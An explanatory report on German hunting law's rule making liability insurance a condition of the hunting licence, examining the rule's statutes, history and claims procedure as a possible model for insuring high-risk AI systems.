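# Compulsory liability insurance as a licence condition: German hunting law as a precedent for high-risk AI systems

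## Liability, insurance and licences: the basic terms

Hunting in Germany requires a licence. The licensing authority must refuse one to anyone who cannot prove they have liability insurance, and must withdraw the licence if the cover later turns out to be missing. Can lawmakers apply the same rule to firms that build or run AI systems?

The rule is in sections 17 and 18 of the Federal Hunting Act of 1952 (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Bundesjagdgesetz*, 2024). It is still current. The hunters' association's comparison of old and new text, Deutscher Jagdverband's *Synopse Wolf im Jagdrecht* (2026), shows that the legislature changed neither section when it added the wolf to the list of huntable animals in April 2026. Whether such a rule would suit AI depends partly on some terms of liability and insurance law, and partly on who in the AI business would have to hold the policy.

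### Liability and the insurance contract

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Under fault liability, the duty arises only if a person caused the harm on purpose or through carelessness. A cyclist who runs a red light and knocks over a pedestrian is liable, but a careful cyclist who hits a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars usually is not, however bad the injury. Fault liability can therefore leave a harmed person with nobody to claim from. *Third-party liability insurance* (2025), a consumer guide from the German financial regulator BaFin, gives the example of a child whose football breaks a neighbour's window. A child under seven is not liable, and the parents are liable only if they were at fault in neglecting their duty to supervise.

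A person who is strictly liable for harm owes compensation even if they were not careless. In Germany, the keeper of a pet dog must compensate someone it bites even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and was on a short lead. Manufacturers in the EU are similarly liable for defective products. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies for the European Commission, proposed strict liability for technologies that carry an increased risk for others, such as robots in public spaces. It proposed keeping fault liability for less dangerous technology, so that users would be liable only if they failed to select, operate, monitor or maintain the system properly. Even under strict liability, the injured person must generally prove what caused the harm.

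Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer deals with such claims in place of the insured person. If the pedestrian demands €30,000 from the cyclist, the cyclist's insurer examines the demand and pays what is owed. It also fights unfounded claims and, according to BaFin, conducts any court case and bears its costs. The insurer pays only where the insured person is liable, which matters a good deal for AI. If the cyclist was careful and owes nothing, the pedestrian receives nothing from the cyclist's insurer.

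The pedestrian is the injured third party, someone harmed by the insured activity who is not a party to the insurance contract. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, illustrate the distinction with a robot that serves food in an expensive restaurant. If the robot collapses and ruins the carpet and the dishes, the restaurant bears the loss, and its owner would need first-party insurance to cover it. If the plates land on a guest, spoil her dress and burn her skin, she is an injured third party, and liability insurance could help her.

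The premium is the price of the insurance contract. Faure and Li explain that, in the simplest case, an insurer calculates it by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. If one cyclist in a thousand causes €50,000 of damage in a year, each cyclist's premium is €50 before the insurer adds its costs and profit. Insurers normally take both numbers from records of past accidents, so a new technology with a short record is hard to price.

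The deductible and the sum insured determine how much of a loss the insurer pays. The deductible, or excess, is the part that the insured person pays first. If the deductible is €150 and a broken window costs €600, the insurer pays €450. People who accept a deductible pay a lower premium. The sum insured is the most the insurer has to pay. Suppose the cyclist is insured for €1 million and the pedestrian, who will never work again, has a claim of €1.4 million. The cyclist owes the remaining €400,000 and must pay it from private savings and property. If the cyclist has neither, lawyers call the cyclist judgment-proof, and the pedestrian does not receive the €400,000. The Federal Hunting Act requires hunters to be insured for at least €500,000 for personal injury and €50,000 for property damage.

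An exclusion is a kind of harm that the insurance does not cover at all. The usual one is intentional harm. Someone who throws a stone through a neighbour's window on purpose, for example, has to pay for the glass themselves. Private policies also exclude damage done at work. Fiedler's *KI-Risiken sind in vielen Haftpflichtpolicen noch „silent“ mitversichert* (September 2026) reports the insurance broker Aon's view that many policies still cover AI harm "silently", because their wording neither names it nor excludes it. Similarly, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect AI developers' liability policies and other businesses' first-party policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. An insurer can end silent cover at the next renewal by adding an exclusion, so a policyholder who has to prove insurance to an authority would need a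 policy that covers AI harm explicitly.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because an insurer bears the loss. For example, a cyclist with full cover may put off replacing worn brakes. Insurers counter it by charging more after a claim, writing conditions into the policy, and setting a deductible, which leaves the policyholder to pay part of each loss. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' trade body, raised moral hazard as an objection to compulsory AI cover in *Key messages on the EC proposal on AILD*, a paper on a planned EU directive on AI liability. It argued that policyholders might neglect prevention because they expect the insurer to pay in any case. Faure and Li expect insurers to encourage prevention, since a company that will have to pay has good reason to check on its customer and insist on precautions. Who is right depends on whether insurers can observe how a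 firm runs its AI systems, which Faure and Li thought in 2022 could be extremely costly.

### A duty to insure, a permit, and a condition that joins them

A duty to insure is a legal obligation to hold insurance cover. A permit is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Lawmakers can create either one alone. For example, they could require every dog keeper to take out liability insurance without requiring a permit to keep a dog. A driving licence is a permit that does not depend on insurance. The driver must pass a test, but the compulsory insurance is tied to the car. An insurance condition combines the two, so the authority refuses or withdraws the permit unless the applicant or holder proves that they have liability insurance.

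The difference matters when cover is missing. Suppose a dog keeper who is legally required to insure stops paying the premium in March and the policy ends. The keeper is now breaking the law, but unless that law provides for routine checks, the authorities may not find out. An official who finds out in June can impose the penalty the law provides, but someone bitten in May has to claim against a keeper with no insurer. A driver's lack of a policy is no ground for refusing or withdrawing a driving licence, so nobody acts against the licence.

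Hunters must prove that they have liability insurance before the authority grants the licence they need to hunt. If the cover later ends, Bavaria's hunting statute, the *BayJG*, requires the hunter to hand in the licence without delay. The insurer's notice that the cover has ended goes to the hunting authority responsible for withdrawing the licence or, if the insurer does not know which authority that is, to the one that issued it. If the authority learns of the missing cover from anyone other than the hunter, it must declare the licence invalid and collect it without delay. These rules apply even if no accident has happened. A hunter can still hold a licence without cover between the day the policy ends and the day the authority gets the licence back, so the insurance condition reduces the risk of encountering an uninsured hunter but does not eliminate it.

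Proposals for AI have mostly concerned the first of these instruments, a duty to insure. In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, but it did not make proof of insurance a condition of a permit. Faure and Li objected that even this duty would make insurers "de facto licensors of AI", because nobody could lawfully use a system that no insurer was willing to cover. They proposed a broader duty to provide financial security, meaning proof of ability to pay in any accepted form, such as a bank guarantee, a firm's own reserves or a pool of operators who share losses. Their description of insurers is almost literally true when a permit requires insurance, because an applicant whom every insurer turns down does not get the permit. The hunting rule allows only insurance, so even a hunter who could pay any likely claim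 out of savings needs a policy.

### Who would have to insure an AI system

Most of the terms here come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The developer is the firm that builds an AI model or system and puts it on the market. EU law calls this firm the provider. According to the table of definitions published by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, the term also covers a firm that has someone else build the system and then markets it under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system in its own activity. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays is a deployer and the program's maker is the developer, while somebody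 who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither.

The AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*), which is far too wide for deciding who should hold a permit. This report uses the narrower sense found in writing on liability, in which the operator is whoever controls a risky activity and would hold the permit for it. In hunting, that is the person with the rifle. In AI, there may be two candidates. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies distinguished a frontend operator, who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, from a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. For example, a hospital decides which patients' X-rays go through a program, while the program's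 maker may change how it reads them with every update. The group wanted strict liability to fall on whichever of the two has more control over the risk.

Two more terms describe the technology itself. A high-risk AI system is one used for a purpose that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as medical devices or hiring. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. Because the first term depends on use and the second on capability, they overlap only in part. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a frontier model that drafts office memos need not be. Neither term measures how much money a victim might be owed. Faure and Li point out that recruitment software is listed because it affects human dignity, which does not make it likely to bankrupt the firm behind it.

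A liability insurer has to pay only if its own customer is liable, so it matters who the law requires to insure. In the example of the guest with the burns, the developer would most likely be liable if the robot fell because of an error in its software design. The restaurant would probably be liable instead if it had ignored the instructions or used the robot for something it was not built to do. If the law made only one of them insure, the guest would be left without an insurer when the other was liable. Making both insure closes this gap, but Faure and Li think that separate policies for every party who might be liable would add unnecessary costs.

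They prefer the car insurance model. In Europe, every car on the road must have liability cover. A person hurt in an accident claims directly from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from a software developer whose mistake caused the crash. For the restaurant, this would mean one policy attached to the robot. The policy would help the guest only if the law also let her claim under it regardless of what had gone wrong inside the machine, so copying the insurance rule without changing the liability rule may achieve very little.

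Liability is moving towards developers. The new EU Product Liability Directive extends manufacturers' liability to software, and Fiedler gives 9 December 2026 as Germany's deadline for putting it into national law. Enforcement also looks easier against developers, at least for frontier models, which few firms can build. Deployers are numerous and work in every trade, and Insurance Europe doubts that an authority could identify all the operators required to insure, since AI has no equivalent of the vehicle registers used for compulsory motor insurance. Making insurance a permit condition would partly solve this problem, because the authority issuing permits would have a list of holders. It would still have to find operators who never applied, and the approach depends on there being an AI permit.

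### What kind of precedent hunting law is

German hunting law is a precedent for AI in the loose sense of a working model of legal design. Lawmakers have written a rule of this type and officials apply it, so others can study how it works before they write their own. Lawyers often use "precedent" more narrowly, for a court ruling that later courts must follow. German hunting law is not binding on AI in that way, so no judge has to treat an AI developer like a hunter and no legislature has to copy the Federal Hunting Act.

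Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses "precedent" in this second sense when he calls nuclear power a precedent for AI. He draws on the nuclear industry to argue that developers of frontier models should bear strict but limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and should have to insure that liability. *The AI Driver's Licence* draws on road traffic and proposes requiring a licence for advanced uses of AI, to make misuse less likely. No published work appears to argue from hunting law to AI, so this comparison rests on the statutes and the literature about AI insurance.

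The insurance requirement in German hunting law is a useful precedent for AI systems only to the extent that their failures resemble hunting accidents. A hunting accident usually has one shooter and a victim who knows at once that something has happened, and even a severe one injures few people.

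## How a German hunting licence depends on insurance

Under section 15 of the Federal Hunting Act, anyone who hunts in Germany must carry a hunting licence in their own name and show it to the police or a game warden on request. Sections 17 and 18 set out when the authority refuses or withdraws a licence, and the states add the administrative detail.

### What the Act requires

The hunting authority where the applicant lives issues the licence, which is valid throughout Germany. An annual licence can last up to three hunting years, each running from 1 April to 31 March. Visitors and occasional hunters can apply for a day licence, which lasts fourteen consecutive days.

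First-time applicants must pass the hunter's examination, which has a written part, an oral and practical part, and a shooting test. Its subjects include wildlife biology, dog handling, weapons law and the hygiene of game meat. Candidates cannot offset a poor shooting result with good marks in the other parts. The states may also require a training course before the examination. Hunters need to pass the examination only once, but the conditions in section 17 apply to every licence.

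Section 17(1), in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the authority to refuse a licence to children under sixteen, people who appear to lack the necessary reliability or physical fitness, and people whose earlier licence is still withdrawn. Under number 4, the authority must also refuse any applicant who does not prove that they have hunting liability insurance of at least €500,000 for personal injury and €50,000 for property damage. The insurer must have its seat in the European Union or a branch in Germany.

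Section 17(2) separately lists people to whom the authority may refuse a licence, including applicants under eighteen, applicants who have not lived in Germany for the past three years, and hunters who have seriously or repeatedly broken the accepted principles of German hunting practice. The authority can weigh the circumstances in those cases. Missing insurance is not on the list, so the authority has no such discretion there.

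The same division between mandatory and discretionary grounds applies to withdrawal. Under section 18, the authority must declare a licence invalid and take it back if a mandatory ground arises, or comes to its attention, after it has issued the licence. If the ground is discretionary, the authority may do so but does not have to. This can look odd, because the authority must take the licence of a hunter whose policy lapses after thirty years without an accident but may let someone who has repeatedly flouted hunting practice keep theirs.

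When the authority withdraws a hunting licence, it does not refund the fee, and it can set a waiting period before the hunter may have a new one. It must also tell the office responsible for weapons permits about the withdrawal. Under section 13, a hunter's lease of a hunting ground ends once the withdrawal is final, or if the licence expires and the hunter does not meet the conditions for a new one in time. Leases should normally run for at least nine years, and a tenant who was at fault must compensate the landowner for the early end, so forgetting to renew an insurance policy could cost the tenant far more than the premium.

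### An application in Bavaria

Bavaria's provision on licences, *Art. 28 Jägerprüfung, Falknerprüfung, Jagdschein*, makes every licence depend on proof of insurance and offers annual licences for one or three years. An administrative guideline, *Jagdhaftpflichtversicherung*, sets out what counts as proof. A companion guideline with the same title dates these instructions to January 1992 and their latest amendment to May 1995.

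A hunter in Rosenheim who applies for a three-year licence starting on 1 April 2027 needs her insurer to confirm in writing that she has a hunting liability policy and that it meets the legal requirements, above all the minimum sum insured. The confirmation must also state when the contract begins and how long it lasts, or how long the confirmation is valid, and it should show the policy number.

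The insurer's confirmation has to cover the whole period of the licence, so hers must run until 31 March 2030. If it ends in December 2029, she will have to ask the insurer for a longer one or apply for a one-year licence instead. The Bavarian rules do not require her to send in another certificate while the licence is running, so the authority checks at the start that the confirmed cover will last as long as the licence.

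A policy from a Swiss insurer without a German branch does not meet the insurance requirement, even if its cover is worldwide. This applies wherever the applicant lives.

Some credit cards include hunting liability insurance, but showing the card to the authority is not enough to prove cover. The guideline gives no reason, but the likely one is that a card does not show the sum insured, the dates of cover or whether the policy meets the legal requirements. The guideline rules out only the "mere" presentation of a card, so a cardholder could presumably still prove cover with a proper certificate from the insurer.

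The authority does not ask for proof that the applicant has paid the premium. The guideline again gives no reason, but a receipt would be of limited use. It would show that the hunter had paid by the day of the application, but the authority needs to know whether the cover still exists a year or two later, and it relies on the insurer for that.

If the hunter stops paying her premiums in 2028, the insurer may end the policy. Unless she then hands in her licence, the authority has to collect it once the insurer's notice arrives. Under the guideline, officials should give these cases priority, because the insurer remains liable to an injured third party for only one month after notifying the authority. The insurer also has a good reason to report the lapse promptly, since the month does not start until it gives notice.

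Upper Austria largely avoids having to take back licences by making their validity depend on payment. According to *Hunting Licence*, a guide from the state government (Land Oberösterreich), hunters there pay an annual fee to the state hunting association, and the fee usually includes the insurance premium. Payment extends the licence for another hunting year, and a hunter who has not paid has no valid licence for that year. The arrangement depends on one body collecting nearly all hunters' premiums, and German hunters have no such body.

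Bavaria amended its hunting act on 26 March 2026 but did not change the insurance condition. The amending law (Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2026) shortened some wording in Article 28 and replaced an outdated reference to the Insurance Contract Act. The guideline still has the old reference and still gives the minimum sums in German marks, with the euro amounts in footnotes.

### Safety conditions and the compensation condition

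Insurance is one of several things an applicant has to show, and it has a different job from the rest.

| Condition | If the applicant falls short | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter's examination, including the shooting test | No first licence | Safety, animal welfare and conservation |
| Age of at least 16 | The authority must refuse | Safety |
| Age of at least 18 | Usually a youth licence at most | Safety |
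| Reliability | The authority must refuse | Safety |
| Physical fitness | The authority must refuse | Safety |
| Liability insurance | The authority must refuse | Compensation |

A youth licence allows sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds to hunt only when a parent or an appointed supervisor with hunting experience is with them, and they may not join group hunts. The reliability requirement mostly concerns guns. A person is considered unreliable if the facts suggest that they will misuse weapons, store them carelessly or give them to people who have no right to them. Certain convictions within the past five years normally rule an applicant out, as does addiction to alcohol or drugs. If officials doubt someone's physical fitness, they can ask for a medical certificate.

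The other conditions are meant to prevent accidents. The insurance condition makes it more likely that a walker who is shot will receive the money the hunter owes, but it does not make the shooting less likely. A hunter must meet every condition, so buying more cover does not make up for failing eyesight, and an excellent marksman still needs a policy.

German hunting law offers limited evidence about whether compulsory insurance would make AI systems safer. Germany's hunters may well be safe, but that would not show that insurance made them so, because the licence also requires an examination and checks on reliability and fitness, which are meant to prevent accidents. A lawmaker who copied only the insurance condition for AI systems would provide a way to pay for accidents without adopting the measures meant to prevent them.

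In one case, lawmakers did separate insurance from the licence. Under the state hunting act in Innenministerium Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Bekanntmachung der Neufassung des Landesjagdgesetzes Nordrhein-Westfalen (LJG-NRW)* (1994), the authority could let owners do limited hunting in places where hunting is otherwise suspended, such as gardens, even if they had no hunting licence and so had not passed the hunter's examination. Owners still had to prove that they had the same liability insurance as a licensed hunter before using firearms, but they did not need it to hunt without them.

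### The falconry ruling

In a case about falconry (hunting with trained birds of prey), the Federal Constitutional Court considered how closely a licence condition must match the licensed activity. From April 1977, the Federal Hunting Act required new falconers to pass a falconry examination in addition to the full hunter's examination. On 5 November 1980, the court declared this combination incompatible with the constitution and void, to the extent laid down in its ruling. The Bundesministerium der Justiz records the decision in a footnote to section 15.

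The hunter's examination covers weapons technology, the handling of rifles and handguns, and shooting, but a falconer hunts with a bird. Under German constitutional law, a restriction on people's freedom must be suitable and necessary for its purpose and proportionate to it, and a shooting test does very little to make falconry safer. Bavaria now has a restricted hunter's examination for falconers, which appears next to the falconry examination in the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Landwirtschaft und Forsten's *Jägerprüfungsordnung* (2024).

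The Act itself makes a similar allowance for falconers. Someone who fails the reliability or fitness requirements of the Weapons Act cannot have an ordinary hunting licence but can still have a falconer's licence. Falconers get no such allowance on insurance. Their licence counts as a hunting licence for the purposes of section 17, so they must prove the same minimum cover as people who hunt with rifles, although a hawk is much less likely than a bullet to disable someone for life.

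The 1980 decision was about an examination, so it does not settle whether that uniform minimum is justified. But a company might use similar reasoning to challenge an insurance condition for AI. If a German law required the same cover for recruitment software as for a surgical robot, the software's maker could argue, much as the falconers could, that the condition was designed for risks its product does not pose. Because almost any activity can lead to some liability, an insurance requirement would probably be easier to defend than a shooting test, and the dispute would then be about the amount of cover.

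### Where the rule came from

Hunting permits are older than the Federal Hunting Act. *Entstehungsgeschichte des Bundesjagdgesetzes* (Goeser 2004), a history written by the Bundestag's research service for members of parliament, traces them to the hunting cards that authorities first issued after the revolution of 1848. The individual states had their own hunting laws until the Nazi government replaced them with the Reich Hunting Act in July 1934. After the war, occupation law governed hunting for seven years. The Federal Hunting Act replaced the Reich Act in November 1952.

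The date when insurance became a condition of the licence is less certain. Goeser compared the federal act with the 1934 act chapter by chapter and found the chapters on licences largely identical. The notable differences he lists are about reliability and fitness, not insurance. A new duty to insure would also have been a notable difference, so his comparison suggests that the condition goes back to 1934, though the comparison is short and may have omitted such a change.

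In East Germany, by contrast, the state insurance institution itself covered hunters, beaters and the people in charge of hunting areas against third-party claims. The rules are in the country's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1954).

The present sums go back to a 1976 reform of the federal act. *Bericht und Antrag des Ausschusses für Ernährung, Landwirtschaft und Forsten* (Schmidt and Bewerunge, 1976), the Bundestag agriculture committee's report on the bill, lists the main innovations, among them the falconry examination and a common standard of reliability for hunting and weapons permits. Compulsory insurance is not on the list, another sign that it already existed. The government had proposed minimum cover of 500,000 marks for personal injury and 50,000 marks for property damage. The committee followed the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and doubled both figures to 1,000,000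 and 100,000 marks. The reform took effect on 1 April 1977.

The committee also extended the maximum term of an annual licence from one year to three to simplify administration. A hunter might then have to prove insurance only once in three years, so the authority came to depend more on insurers to report policies that ended early.

The conversion to the euro cut the Act's minimum by about two per cent, from a million marks (about €511,300) to €500,000. The amount has otherwise not changed since 1977, and inflation has made it worth far less. Upper Austria's minimum, set in a 2024 regulation, is €5 million per event for injuries and property damage together. The pedestrian in the earlier example, who could never work again, had a claim of €1.4 million. A hunter with the German minimum who caused that injury would have to pay €900,000 of the claim personally.

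According to the Deutscher Jagdverband, Parliament changed other parts of the Act in the wolf amendment of April 2026, such as the rules on ammunition and fines, but did not raise the insurance sums. A fixed sum in an AI statute is likely to go out of date too, and probably faster, because the size of possible AI losses is changing much more quickly than that of hunting losses. A figure that a ministry can adjust by regulation, as in Upper Austria, would be easier to keep up to date.

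### The cover hunters buy

Germany had 435,930 licence holders in 2023, or 5.2 for every 1,000 inhabitants, according to DJV's *Verbandsbericht 2024* (2024), the annual report of the national hunters' association. That was 36 per cent more than in 1993. Hunting is most common in the north, with 10 hunters per 1,000 inhabitants in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. Every licence holder needed a policy, so the condition works for a large group of private individuals, not just a few professionals. No comparable national count of hunting accidents appears to be public, so outsiders cannot work out what the cover ought to cost.

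Many hunters can get insurance through a group policy instead of finding an insurer themselves. The Federal Hunting Act lets the states permit group policies if joining is voluntary, and North Rhine-Westphalia's act expressly allowed them. The hunters' association of Saxony-Anhalt describes its group policy with the insurer Generali in *Information des Landesjagdverbandes Sachsen-Anhalt e. V. und der Generali Versicherung*. The policy pays up to €5 million per event for personal injury, property damage and financial loss combined. That is ten times the legal minimum for injuries and a hundred times the minimum for property damage.

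The policy covers more than shooting accidents. It includes harm done by up to three hunting dogs, even when they are at home and not hunting, and harm to people who eat game that the hunter has sold. It also covers a hunter who organises a group hunt or employs beaters or a gamekeeper. The insurer does not pay for criminal acts with weapons, damage that wild animals do to crops, or harm caused with a car or an aircraft. The policy also excludes damage to things the hunter has rented or borrowed and accidents at work within the hunter's own operation.

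These limits are mostly clear enough for a hunter to know in advance what the policy covers. But a hunter whose certificate satisfies the licensing authority can still cause harm that the policy excludes, for instance by driving into someone on the way to the hunting ground. The injured person would then have to claim from the car's insurer. An authority that accepted certificates from AI companies would need to know what the policies excluded, because AI has no equally familiar set of other policies to cover those harms.

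The association's description gives no premium per hunter. It refers to a single total premium for the group contract, which also pays for insuring the dogs, and to occasional increases under the framework agreement. It mentions no discount for years without a claim or surcharge after an accident. If the association divides the cost equally, careless and careful members pay the same, so the price gives neither a reason to take more care. Individual policies from other insurers may work differently, but under a group policy like this one, a hunter's carelessness is mainly a matter for the licensing authority, which can act on it under the reliability rules.

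An insurer can ignore individual records if claims are infrequent and the group is large enough to spread their cost. Generali offers ten times the compulsory cover for injuries on those terms, which suggests that a private insurer can easily cover hunting accidents. The low German minimum is therefore evidently not due to insurers refusing to sell more.

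## What a hunter's insurer owes the injured person

A liability insurer normally pays only what its customer owes, so a person hurt by a hunter must first have a claim against the hunter. German law has different liability rules for shootings, harm caused by dogs and damage to fields. Because hunters must be insured, the injured person also has rights against the insurer that they would lack if the insurance were voluntary. Some of these rights remain even if the hunter has stopped paying premiums.

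### When a hunter is liable

Section 823 of the Civil Code requires anyone who intentionally or carelessly injures another person or damages their property to pay compensation. This is fault liability, and German law has no stricter rule for firearms. A hiker with a gunshot wound has to prove that the hunter's bullet hit her and that the hunter was careless.

Carelessness is often easy to show. A hunter must identify the target before firing and make sure that the ground behind it will stop the bullet. The Federal Hunting Act also prohibits hunting wherever it would endanger human life in the circumstances. A hunter who shoots a jogger at dusk after mistaking him for a wild boar therefore has little defence.

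A careless hunter owes the cost of treatment and care, lost earnings, and a sum for pain and suffering. If the victim dies, the hunter owes support to the victim's dependants. A court can reduce the award if the victim was partly to blame, for instance by walking past warning signs into a group hunt.

A hunter's liability insurer often owes nothing to an injured beater, someone who drives game towards the hunters. If the tenant of a hunting ground employs a beater and accidentally shoots him, statutory accident insurance pays for the injury. In return, the tenant owes the beater no damages unless he acted on purpose.

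Under section 833 of the Civil Code, a dog's keeper is strictly liable if, for example, the dog runs onto a road during a hunt and a cyclist falls. There is an exception for domestic animals that serve their keeper's occupation or livelihood. A professional forester can therefore avoid liability by proving that he supervised the dog properly, but someone who hunts for pleasure is liable however well he supervised it.

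The Federal Hunting Act has its own rules on damage to land. Under section 33, whoever holds the hunting rights must compensate the landowner or farmer for damage caused by improper hunting, even if a guest or gamekeeper did it. Under section 29, the landowners' hunting association must pay for damage that deer, wild boar and certain other game do to crops and trees, regardless of fault, though the tenant often takes on this duty in the lease. A farmer generally has to report damage to fields within a week of learning of it. The Generali group policy excludes game damage, probably because boar dig up fields every year and the tenant can expect to pay for it.

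### A ricochet when nobody was careless

Suppose a hunter fires at a deer from a raised hide, with a slope of soft earth behind the animal. A buried stone deflects the bullet, which hits a hiker on a path the hunter could not see. If he took all the care the situation required, he owes her nothing under section 823, and his insurer owes her nothing either. Her health insurer pays for treatment, but nobody has to compensate her for pain or make up the rest of her lost income.

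Such cases are probably uncommon, because every hunter learns that bullets can ricochet. A court would likely find a hunter careless for firing at stony or frozen ground.

Some hunting policies include a clause under which the insurer pays for gunshot injuries even if the hunter was not at fault. The Federal Hunting Act does not require this clause, so an injured hiker benefits only if the hunter's policy includes it. Even then, the insurer makes the promise to the hunter, and the wording of the policy determines whether the hiker can enforce it herself.

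This gap could be wider for AI. A developer may have tested a system with all reasonable care and still be unable to explain why it gave a patient the wrong dose. To protect such patients, lawmakers could make the developer strictly liable, or leave liability law alone and require every compulsory policy to include a clause like the one some hunters buy.

### What changes when insurance is compulsory

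Sections 113 to 124 of the Insurance Contract Act (Versicherungsvertragsgesetz) apply whenever a legal rule requires someone to take out liability insurance. The Federal Hunting Act therefore does not need its own rules on how victims get paid. If a German statute required AI developers to take out liability insurance, the same sections would apply unless the statute provided otherwise.

Under section 113, the insurer must certify that the policy meets the named legal requirement and state the sum insured. The hunter takes this certificate to the licensing authority. Section 114 sets a default minimum for compulsory policies of €250,000 per event and €1 million per year, but the Federal Hunting Act replaces it with its own figures. If lawmakers required AI insurance without setting a minimum sum, the default would apply, and it would not cover even one severe injury.

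An insurer may define what a compulsory policy covers, but not in a way that endangers the purpose of the insurance. A hunting policy may exclude car accidents, because cars have their own compulsory cover, but excluding all rifle accidents would defeat the policy's purpose. Courts have to decide the cases in between. An AI insurer would have much more room to argue for exclusions, since nobody has settled which harms a standard AI policy must include.

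The insurer cannot subtract the hunter's deductible or unpaid premiums from the victim's compensation. If the deductible is €1,000, the insurer pays the victim in full and collects the €1,000 from the hunter.

#### Claiming from the insurer

The hiker usually has to claim from the hunter. If he disputes the claim, she sues him, and once she has a judgment she can have a court seize his right to be indemnified by the insurer. The hunter can also assign that right to her. The insurer normally handles the negotiations, so many victims deal with it from the beginning even though they have no direct claim against it.

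Section 115 gives the injured person a direct claim against the hunter's insurer if the hunter is insolvent or his whereabouts are unknown. The second case covers only a known hunter who has disappeared. If nobody knows who fired, she does not know which insurer to approach. Fenchurch Law's *Comparing English and German Insurance Law*, a law firm's guide, notes that both claims exist only for compulsory insurance. German construction companies, for example, have no duty to insure, so someone injured by an insolvent builder cannot use section 115. English law allows direct claims against any liability insurer.

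Motor accident victims can always claim directly from the insurer. Under the 2024 reform of motor insurance (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2021/2118 im Hinblick auf die Kraftfahrzeug-Haftpflichtversicherung*, 2024), the insurer then has three months to make a reasoned offer or explain why it disputes the claim. Victims can also find out who the insurer is from a central information office. Hunting has no such office, so the hiker would have to ask the hunter or the authority that holds his certificate. She should ask quickly, because section 119 gives her two weeks from learning of the accident to notify the insurer, although the Act sets no penalty for missing that deadline.

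#### When the insurer owes the hunter nothing

An insurer may not have to cover a hunter who concealed an illness when he applied, broke a condition of the policy, or failed to pay. Mannheimer Versicherung's *Kompendium Gesetzesauszüge* (2016), an insurer's reprint of the statute, sets out the rules for late premiums. The insurer must give the hunter at least two weeks to pay and warn him of the consequences. If he misses that deadline, the insurer can end the contract immediately, and it owes him nothing for an accident that happens while the premium is still unpaid.

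If the insurance were voluntary, the hiker would have a claim only against the hunter. Under section 117(1), a compulsory insurer still has to pay the injured third party. She had no say in the contract and could not check whether the hunter had paid his premium, so his default does not count against her. The licensing authority also has less need to ask for proof of payment, because an unpaid premium does not deprive a victim of cover as long as the contract exists.

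After the contract ends, section 117(2) protects the injured person through a month of continued cover. The month starts when the insurer notifies the authority, but never before the contract ends, and this protection also applies if the policy expires. If the authority has already received confirmation of a new policy when the accident happens, the old insurer no longer has to pay.

The month of continued cover applies only if the law names an authority to receive the notice, as Bavaria's does. If an AI statute required insurance but named no such authority, victims would have no cover from the day the contract ended.

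Section 117(3) limits this protection. The insurer pays only up to the compulsory minimum, even if the hunter had bought more cover, and only for risks that the policy covered. It also need not pay for anything the victim can recover from a social insurer or from another insurer that covers her loss.

A drafting mistake nearly made these rules fail. The government's bill for the present Insurance Contract Act gave every victim of a compulsorily insured person a direct claim, and the other sections referred to it. Parliament then restricted the direct claim but left the references in place. The Bundestag legal committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2007) noted that victims without a direct claim would have no protection when the insurer owed its customer nothing. They would also have had to bear the customer's deductible. Parliament corrected the text before it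 took effect in January 2008, but the version in the Federal Law Gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) of November 2007 still contains the mistake. In these sections, the amendment published in the Bundesgesetzblatt of 2024 changed only the description of motor insurance in section 115.

#### When the sum insured runs out

Section 118 sets the order of payment if the claims from one accident exceed the sum insured. Injured people come first, for losses they cannot recover elsewhere. Other losses of private individuals and companies, such as damaged property, come next. Private insurers and others who have already compensated a victim and taken over the claim are third, followed by social insurers in the same position. Any remaining claims come last.

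When the sum insured is too small to cover all claims, claimants of equal rank share it in proportion to their losses. If one bullet injures two hikers, with uncovered losses of €600,000 and €200,000, and the sum insured is €500,000, the hikers receive €375,000 and €125,000, and their health insurers get nothing from the policy.

A victim who comes forward late can lose this priority. If the insurer has already paid out the whole sum and had no reason to expect another claim, it does not have to pay again. This rarely matters after a shooting, because victims usually know at once that they are hurt, but someone harmed by a faulty AI system may not find out for years.

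### The hiker and the unpaid premium

Suppose a hunter in Bavaria carelessly shoots a hiker and causes her €800,000 of harm. Her health insurer pays €200,000 of this for operations and rehabilitation. The other €600,000 is for lost earnings, care, alterations to her home, and pain and suffering. For simplicity, future losses are counted as a single sum and no other social insurer pays.

The hunter is insured for the statutory minimum of €500,000 for personal injury, but he has not paid the premium due on 1 April 2028. The insurer sends a reminder with a deadline of 2 May and declares that the contract will end if he has not paid by then. He does not pay. The insurer's notice reaches the hunting authority on 9 May, so the month of continued cover ends on 9 June.

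| Situation | Hunting insurer pays the hiker | She must claim from the hunter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Premium paid, policy in force | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Accident on 20 May, within the month | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| Accident on 20 June, after the month | €0 | €600,000 |
| Accident on 20 June, insurer never gave notice | €500,000 | €100,000 |

If the hunter has a paid-up minimum policy, the health insurer could in principle claim its €200,000 from the hunting insurer, because the hiker's right to that money has passed to the health insurer. But the hiker's own claim takes priority, and her losses use up the whole insured sum, leaving her €100,000 short.

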